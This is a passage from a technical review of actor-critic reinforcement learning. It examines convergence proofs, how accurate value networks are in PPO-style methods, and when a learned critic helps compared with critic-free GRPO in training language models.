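They conclude that rewards can change as fast as the actor without slowing convergence, but their proof does not support this. When it adds up the effect of reward changes, it treats the sum of 1/α_t² as a sum of 1/t. With α_t proportional to 1/√t, it is a sum of t, so the third term is √(FT). Keeping the 1/√T rate therefore requires F to be of order 1/T², which means reward changes must shrink like 1/t while the actor's steps shrink like 1/√t. The formula in their corollary uses reward steps of order 1/t, so the rate holds in that case.

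The stronger claim is false in general. Suppose the actor does gradient ascent on J = −(θ−u)²/2 while the reward parameter u moves by v times the actor's step size at each step. The actor then settles at a distance v behind u, and the gradient norm stays at v however long training lasts.

The paper also improves the rate for fixed rewards. Its algorithm restarts episodes with probability 1−γ at each step, so the effect of old policies on the state distribution shrinks by a factor of γ per step, no matter how slowly the environment mixes. This avoids the (log T)² factor in Chen and Zhao's bound, though that bound is for average reward and needs no restarts.

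### A standard run in the bounds

The theorem of Hu and colleagues limits the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's. If its remaining constants are 1, the ratio can be at most about κ⁴(1−γ)², where κ is the strength of TD learning's pull. The last layer of a standard value network has 64 features. If that feature vector has length at most 1, κ is at most about 0.03. At γ = 0.99, the actor's step size must then be at least about ten billion times smaller than the critic's.

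Bhandari and colleagues' bound for a linear critic has explicit constants but is no more informative. Suppose the policy stays fixed for a standard run of a million steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Values can then reach 100, so with feature vectors of length at most 1, the weight vector may need a length of 100, and a single update can have a length of about 200. With a mixing time of 100 steps, the bound on the root-mean-square distance from TD's fixed point is about 1600, although every value lies between 0 and 100. Lowering the bound to 10 would take about 600 trillion steps. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because it changes the values and the bound by the same factor.

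For PPO, the theorem of Su and colleagues gives an error floor of about 350 G²A_max² with episodes of 1000 steps and D = 0.01. That D is stricter than the limits of 0.04 to 0.13 that Ilyas and colleagues' grid search chose for TRPO, a related algorithm that constrains the divergence directly. The bound is uninformative if A_max also limits the true advantages, because the squared gradient norm then can't exceed G²A_max² anyway. D would have to fall below about 0.00003 for this part of the floor to improve on that limit. The theorem also has a term for finite batches, and it doesn't formally cover continuous control, since it requires either finitely many possible trajectories or a table.

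### How accurate are value networks?

Ilyas and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. The value networks fitted their training targets well, even on states held out from training. But their predictions on those states were about 50% off from the returns the policy actually earned. Some of this gap may come from noise in the returns.

The way PPO computes its critic's targets helps explain how the critic can fit them closely and still be far from the true values. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step gives a true value of 100 and a target of 16.8 plus 0.83 times the critic's old prediction. If the old prediction is 50, the target is about 58, so a critic that fits it perfectly is still 42% too low. Under a fixed policy, this error would shrink tenfold in about 13 iterations, but in training the policy changes at every iteration.

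They also compared gradient estimates from the usual 2000 or so samples with a near-exact gradient from ten million. On Humanoid, the correlation was poor, sometimes zero or negative, and got worse as training progressed, but the agents kept improving. The theorems allow noisy gradients as long as the noise averages out, so this doesn't contradict them. If the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.1, the noise is about ten times as large as the signal, but the average of 100 independent estimates would have a cosine of about 0.7.

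Their results on PPO's objective are harder to reconcile with the theory. Early in training, steps that raised the objective also raised the true reward. Later, PPO's steps often lowered the true reward, even when computed from far more samples. TRPO's steps matched the true reward much better with more samples. More data can reduce noise in the gradient, but it can't correct an objective that stops tracking the true reward a full step away from the old policy.

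Despite its errors, the value network was very useful, as agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A baseline fitted to five million samples from the current policy reduced gradient noise much more than the value network did, so there was still a lot to gain from a more accurate critic.

### Larger critics and different losses

A single critic has to fit a sequence of changing targets, and neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Skander Moalla and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO's networks lose plasticity as their internal features become less varied, and that this can end in a collapse in performance. The theorems for wide networks exclude this problem because their assumptions keep the features almost fixed.

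Recent work changes the critic's architecture and loss. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hojoon Lee and colleagues limited the growth of weights and features in SAC's networks and trained the critic to predict a distribution of returns. With these changes, larger networks performed better across 57 control tasks. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), Michal Nauman and colleagues trained large critics on many tasks at once with a classification loss. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of value ranges, so its error signal stays bounded when a target jumps, whereas with squared error the signal grows in proportion to the jump.

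These gains are measured in returns, which don't show how much of the improvement comes from more accurate values and how much from more stable training. The convergence theorems don't explain the gains either, because they assume squared error.

### Do only differences between actions matter?

One explanation for why policies improve despite inaccurate critics is that only the critic's errors in comparing actions can distort the actor's updates. PPO's advantage calculation supports this. If the true value is 100 everywhere and the critic predicts 50, the error shifts the GAE advantage estimates by only 8.4, the same amount for every action. Normalising the advantages removes this shift.

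An experiment by Su and colleagues also fits this explanation. They ran PPO on an eight-step chain, where the agent earns 1 each time it repeats its previous action, and compared a slowly trained critic with a fast one and with exact values. The slow critic's mean squared error was 0.92, 14 times the fast critic's 0.066, but all three versions ended with a return of about 6.0 out of a possible 6.3. This test is unusually forgiving of critic error because the two possible states at each step differ only in the agent's last action and have nearly equal values if the policy treats them alike. A critic that is wrong by the same amount in both states doesn't push the actor toward the wrong action.

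Critic accuracy still matters, because errors that cancel on average add noise to each update. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) tested whether better critics help by periodically making randomly perturbed copies of the critic and keeping the one with the lowest prediction error on recent data. With 25 runs per method on MuJoCo tasks, this improved the gradient estimates and returns of PPO, DDPG and TD3 without extra environment steps.

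The explanation is also weaker for SAC and TD3. PPO's comparisons between actions come largely from about 17 steps of real rewards, so its critic can be badly wrong without reversing them. In SAC and TD3 the comparisons come from the critic, and the actor seeks actions with high value estimates, which tend to be overestimates. This may be why removing one of TD3's two critics hurt performance so much on Ant.

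## When does a learned critic help in training language models?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the language model is the actor, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The next state is the old text plus the new token. If the reward comes only at the end, the advantage of every token before the last is exactly V(s′) − V(s), the change the token makes to the expected reward. An exact critic would therefore give noise-free advantages, as in Labbi and colleagues' log(1/ε) result.

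Critic-free policy gradients nevertheless dominate language-model training, and nearly all methods assign credit from full returns instead of bootstrapping, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

### Why developers dropped the critic

A language model usually receives one reward at the end of an answer, for example 1 if a maths solution is correct and 0 if it is not. With no discounting and λ = 1, the critic's target is this reward at every token, so the 2000 training targets from a 2000-token answer all come from one outcome.

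*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons. Pretraining has already made the actor good when reinforcement learning starts, while the critic still has to learn that actor's values. The critic also takes up memory, since it is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of a next token.

The usual λ = 0.95 in generalised advantage estimation made things worse. It gives the final reward a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³, in the advantage of a token 1000 positions earlier, so updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularised critic-free training, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They tried λ = 0.999888, which gives the final reward a weight of 40% for a token 8192 positions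 earlier. On a set of reasoning puzzles, this setting earned clearly more reward than λ = 1, so a coarse search can miss the useful range.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and every token of answer i gets the advantage

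(r_i − r̄)/σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each token of a correct answer gets +1.73 and each token of a wrong one −0.58. A group in which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, has no effect on the actor. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, which gives prompts different weights depending on how much their rewards vary.

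GRPO's group mean estimates the value of the prompt, but not of later states. If an answer's one decisive insight comes in the second step, GRPO rewards the routine algebra afterwards just as much. This adds noise to the gradient but no bias, because tokens that make no difference get positive and negative advantages that cancel on average. Including r_i in its own baseline is also harmless, because it only shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/G.

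*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that critic-free training works because backpropagation through the attention layers carries information about value to earlier tokens. The derivation replaces discrete tokens with a continuous, differentiable process. A simpler explanation is that the group comparison is unbiased, which is sufficient if there are enough samples to average out the noise.

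### Alignment and noise scale

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples are enough. It describes any gradient estimator by two numbers, its alignment and its noise scale. Let g be the true policy gradient, and let μ and V be the mean and total variance of the estimate from one trajectory. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between μ and g, and the noise scale ν is V/‖μ‖².

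The derivation compares two properties of the average over a batch of B trajectories:

1. The component of the batch gradient along g has mean c‖μ‖, whatever B is.
2. The batch gradient has variance V/B, so its mean squared length is ‖μ‖² + V/B = ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B).

Dividing the mean component by the root-mean-square length gives

expected cosine with g ≈ c/√(1 + ν/B)

The formula is approximate because it divides two averages instead of averaging the ratio. It works well when the length of the batch gradient varies little between batches. The cosine is a sensible measure because the gradient's length has little effect on the steps common optimisers take, and the gain in reward from a small step of fixed length is proportional to the cosine.

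A larger batch shrinks ν/B but can't raise the cosine above c. With λ = 1, the critic's errors affect only ν, so c is 1. With λ below 1, they also lower c, and this bias causes the error floors in the theorems.

For example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4000, a lightly bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1000, and a heavily bootstrapped one has c = 0.6 and ν = 400. The expected cosines are:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, light | PPO, heavy |
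|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

B\* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P)/(c_G² − c_P²)

where the subscripts P and G stand for PPO and GRPO. For the light version this is (0.81 × 4000 − 1000)/0.19, or about 11,800, and for the heavy version it is 1625. If c is 1 for both methods, they never cross. The one with less noise stays ahead at every batch size, but by a margin that vanishes.

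Longer tasks raise the noise in the gradient estimate. With a single reward at the end, REINFORCE multiplies that reward by the sum of ∇log π over the trajectory's H actions. Each term averages to zero given what came before, so the cross terms vanish, and the mean squared length of the sum is at most CH, where C bounds the mean square of each term. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate is also at most CH. If the true gradient doesn't shrink as H grows, the bound on ν grows in proportion to H. Multiplying both noise scales by the same factor multiplies B\* by that factor.

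Wei and colleagues measured c and ν on the control tasks Pendulum and HalfCheetah, using about two million trajectories to estimate each true gradient. Estimates of c and ν from batches of 65,536 predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic reduced alignment and increased the noise scale.

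### What happened in training

Wei and colleagues then compared the methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All methods used the same actor objective, and the reward always came at the end. In the maths runs, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 problems. In the terminal runs, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer in up to 64 turns.

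They adjusted λ to each answer's length so that the observed reward kept a chosen weight in the first token's advantage. In long answers, this weight was about 0.005%, 14% or 51%, and the critic's predictions made up the rest. The table shows average test scores in per cent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, 0.005% | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
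| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped at small batch sizes, but its advantage disappeared as batches grew. The most heavily bootstrapped PPO fell behind GRPO in maths from a batch size of 1,024 and didn't catch up with four times as much data, because more samples reduce noise but not bias. The PPO versions that gave more weight to the real reward ended level with GRPO, as the formula predicts for estimators with similar alignment.

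The control tasks show the effect of horizon more cleanly, because nothing else changed. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5-step episodes, 256 with 25 steps and 65,536 with 200 steps. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, the two lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO were still ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. Removing bootstrapping entirely (λ = 1) changed PPO's scores by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the lightest bootstrapping, so most of the critic's benefit there came from its use as a baseline.

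### Counting the cost of the critic

A critic also uses compute, so Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU-hours of each run. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 trajectories per update scored 33.8 after 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 trajectories and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which was done once for all the PPO runs. With pretraining included, a single PPO run would use about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 trajectories, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute.

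Generating text accounts for about 80% of GRPO's compute in the terminal tasks, so a critic that reduces the number of trajectories needed can save more compute than it uses. Slower environments or paid tools would strengthen the case for a critic.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error bars cover only the randomness of evaluation. GRPO used 16 answers per task, so a batch of 128 answers covered only 8 different tasks, while PPO's covered 128. Wei and colleagues checked that groups of 16 were close to optimal in maths and control, but didn't check this in the terminal tasks. They used one starting model per language task and fixed numbers of updates, and they didn't vary the sizes of the actor and critic. They measured alignment and noise scale during training only in the control tasks, and the formula describes only a single update.

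### Explained variance

Batch size and horizon determine how much a good critic could help. Whether a particular critic does help also depends on its accuracy, which developers usually track with the explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V̂)/Var(R), where R is the final reward and V̂ is the critic's prediction of it. The explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why its sign matters. Let P_B be the variance of the true values across states, P_A the variance of the critic's error, and N the variance of the outcome that remains once the state is known. If the critic's error is independent of that remaining randomness, then Var(R) = P_B + N and Var(R − V̂) = P_A + N, so

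explained variance = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + N)

The fraction of variance that a critic explains is positive exactly when subtracting its prediction leaves less variance than subtracting a constant. If the chance of success is 0.8 in half of the states and 0.2 in the rest, the variance between states is P_B = 0.09 and the variance within states is N = 0.16, so even a perfect critic explains only 36% of the total. A critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 explains 20%, and one whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 explains none.

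EVPO uses the critic as the baseline when the critic's explained variance is positive in a group of answers, and the group mean otherwise. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps of PPO training. Replacing the critic with the group mean during an early phase sped up learning. On FrozenLake, a grid game where the player must reach a goal without falling into holes, adding random noise to a trained critic steadily lowered performance.

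| Best validation success rate | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.314 | 0.156 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.611 | 0.234 | 0.684 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.303 |
| Maths | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.416 |

Each figure comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, at the best point in training. EVPO's lead in maths amounts to about one problem in 32, which could be chance, but its lead on Sokoban is far too large for that. Pan and colleagues also prove that EVPO's advantages never have more variance than those from the better of the two baselines. The proof uses the true explained variance, but the algorithm only estimates it from a few answers. EVPO also chooses the baseline using the rewards of the same answers it then applies that baseline to, which can bias the gradient.

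Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this bias with TETHER, a method whose baseline is ρV̂ plus (1 − ρ) times the mean reward of the other answers in the group. TETHER starts with ρ = 0, so its baseline is initially the group mean. After each update, the algorithm refits ρ to predict rewards as well as possible, and uses the result only on later batches. TETHER beat the plain critic on all four tasks tested and the group mean on two, but it still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

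### Do critics track progress within an answer?

A critic can have positive explained variance just by predicting which prompts are easy, and GRPO's group mean already accounts for prompt difficulty. To improve on GRPO, the critic has to detect changes in the chance of success over the course of an answer.

Researchers can test a language model's critic directly by feeding a partial answer back to the model, sampling several continuations and counting how many succeed. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) uses such estimates to show that PPO's value networks often misjudge partial solutions and barely beat chance when ranking alternative next steps. Its method trains the actor on the sampled estimates instead of a critic's. It outperformed PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems, and reached the baselines' best accuracy up to three times faster in wall-clock time.

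The estimates are unbiased with any number of continuations, but noisy. With eight continuations and a success rate of 0.5, each value has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two values has a standard error of 0.25. Since most steps barely change the chance of success, the method relies on averaging over many steps. It also needs more computation as answers get longer.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that sampled values jump sharply between neighbouring steps while the critic's predictions stay nearly flat. They trace this partly to the shared target. For predictions v_t with mean v̄ in one answer with reward R,

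average (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v_t

so the loss on each answer penalises any variation within it. This can't be the whole explanation, because across many answers the true values still minimise the expected loss. The penalty matters because the critic hardly ever receives the same partial answer twice, and so has little data to show that the variation is real. In the report's terms, flattening is then mostly statistical error. Their second cause fits this reading. Neighbouring states differ by one token and produce nearly identical updates, so thousands of targets contain much less information than their number suggests.

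A flat critic also explains some of the results of Wei and colleagues. If V̂ equals v at every token, generalised advantage estimation gives each token an advantage of R − v, multiplied by λ once for every token that follows it. At λ = 1, every token in the answer gets the same credit, as with a group-style baseline. At smaller λ, early tokens get too little credit, which changes the direction of the gradient.

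Li and colleagues changed only the critic's loss, applying it at three well-separated positions in each answer instead of at every position. The critic's mean squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answers, and the trained policies also improved.

### Giving the critic more information

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the actor never gets. This doesn't bias the gradient at λ = 1 if the extra information is independent of the current token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, as do the other answers in the group and their rewards, but feedback on the answer itself doesn't because it depends on the token.

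Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model and λ = 1. The informed critic explained more variance than the ordinary one in all four experiments and led to higher rewards. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group mean. The ordinary critic nearly has to solve the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, whereas the informed critic only has to compare the grid with the solution it was given.

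Wei and colleagues found much less benefit in maths. At the last token, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variance and an ordinary one 53%, but the trained models' test accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, so the extra accuracy came late, when few decisions remained for it to inform.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) combines an informed critic with several other changes, including predictions limited to the range of possible rewards, full-return targets and a λ that depends on answer length. The combination matched or beat a group baseline in maths while sampling one answer per prompt, with models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

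### Critics that reason before they answer

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, ask whether ordinary critics are too small. They froze the actor and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and results varied sharply between random seeds. Shan and colleagues suggest that a critic that outputs a value in one pass computes in too few sequential steps to work out whether a partial solution will succeed.

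Their generative critic writes out its reasoning, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower at every size and fell as the critic grew. Policy-specific training was essential. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The table shows how often each type of critic picked the best of several candidate next steps.

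| Candidates | Chance | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

In full training runs with an 8-billion-parameter actor, the average score on six maths benchmarks was 50.2% with GRPO, 50.4% with a pretrained one-pass critic and 51.9% with the generative critic. An iteration with the generative critic uses about 2.1 times as much compute as one of standard PPO. Shan and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal compute, so the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO could have closed the 1.7-point gap by using the same compute for larger batches.
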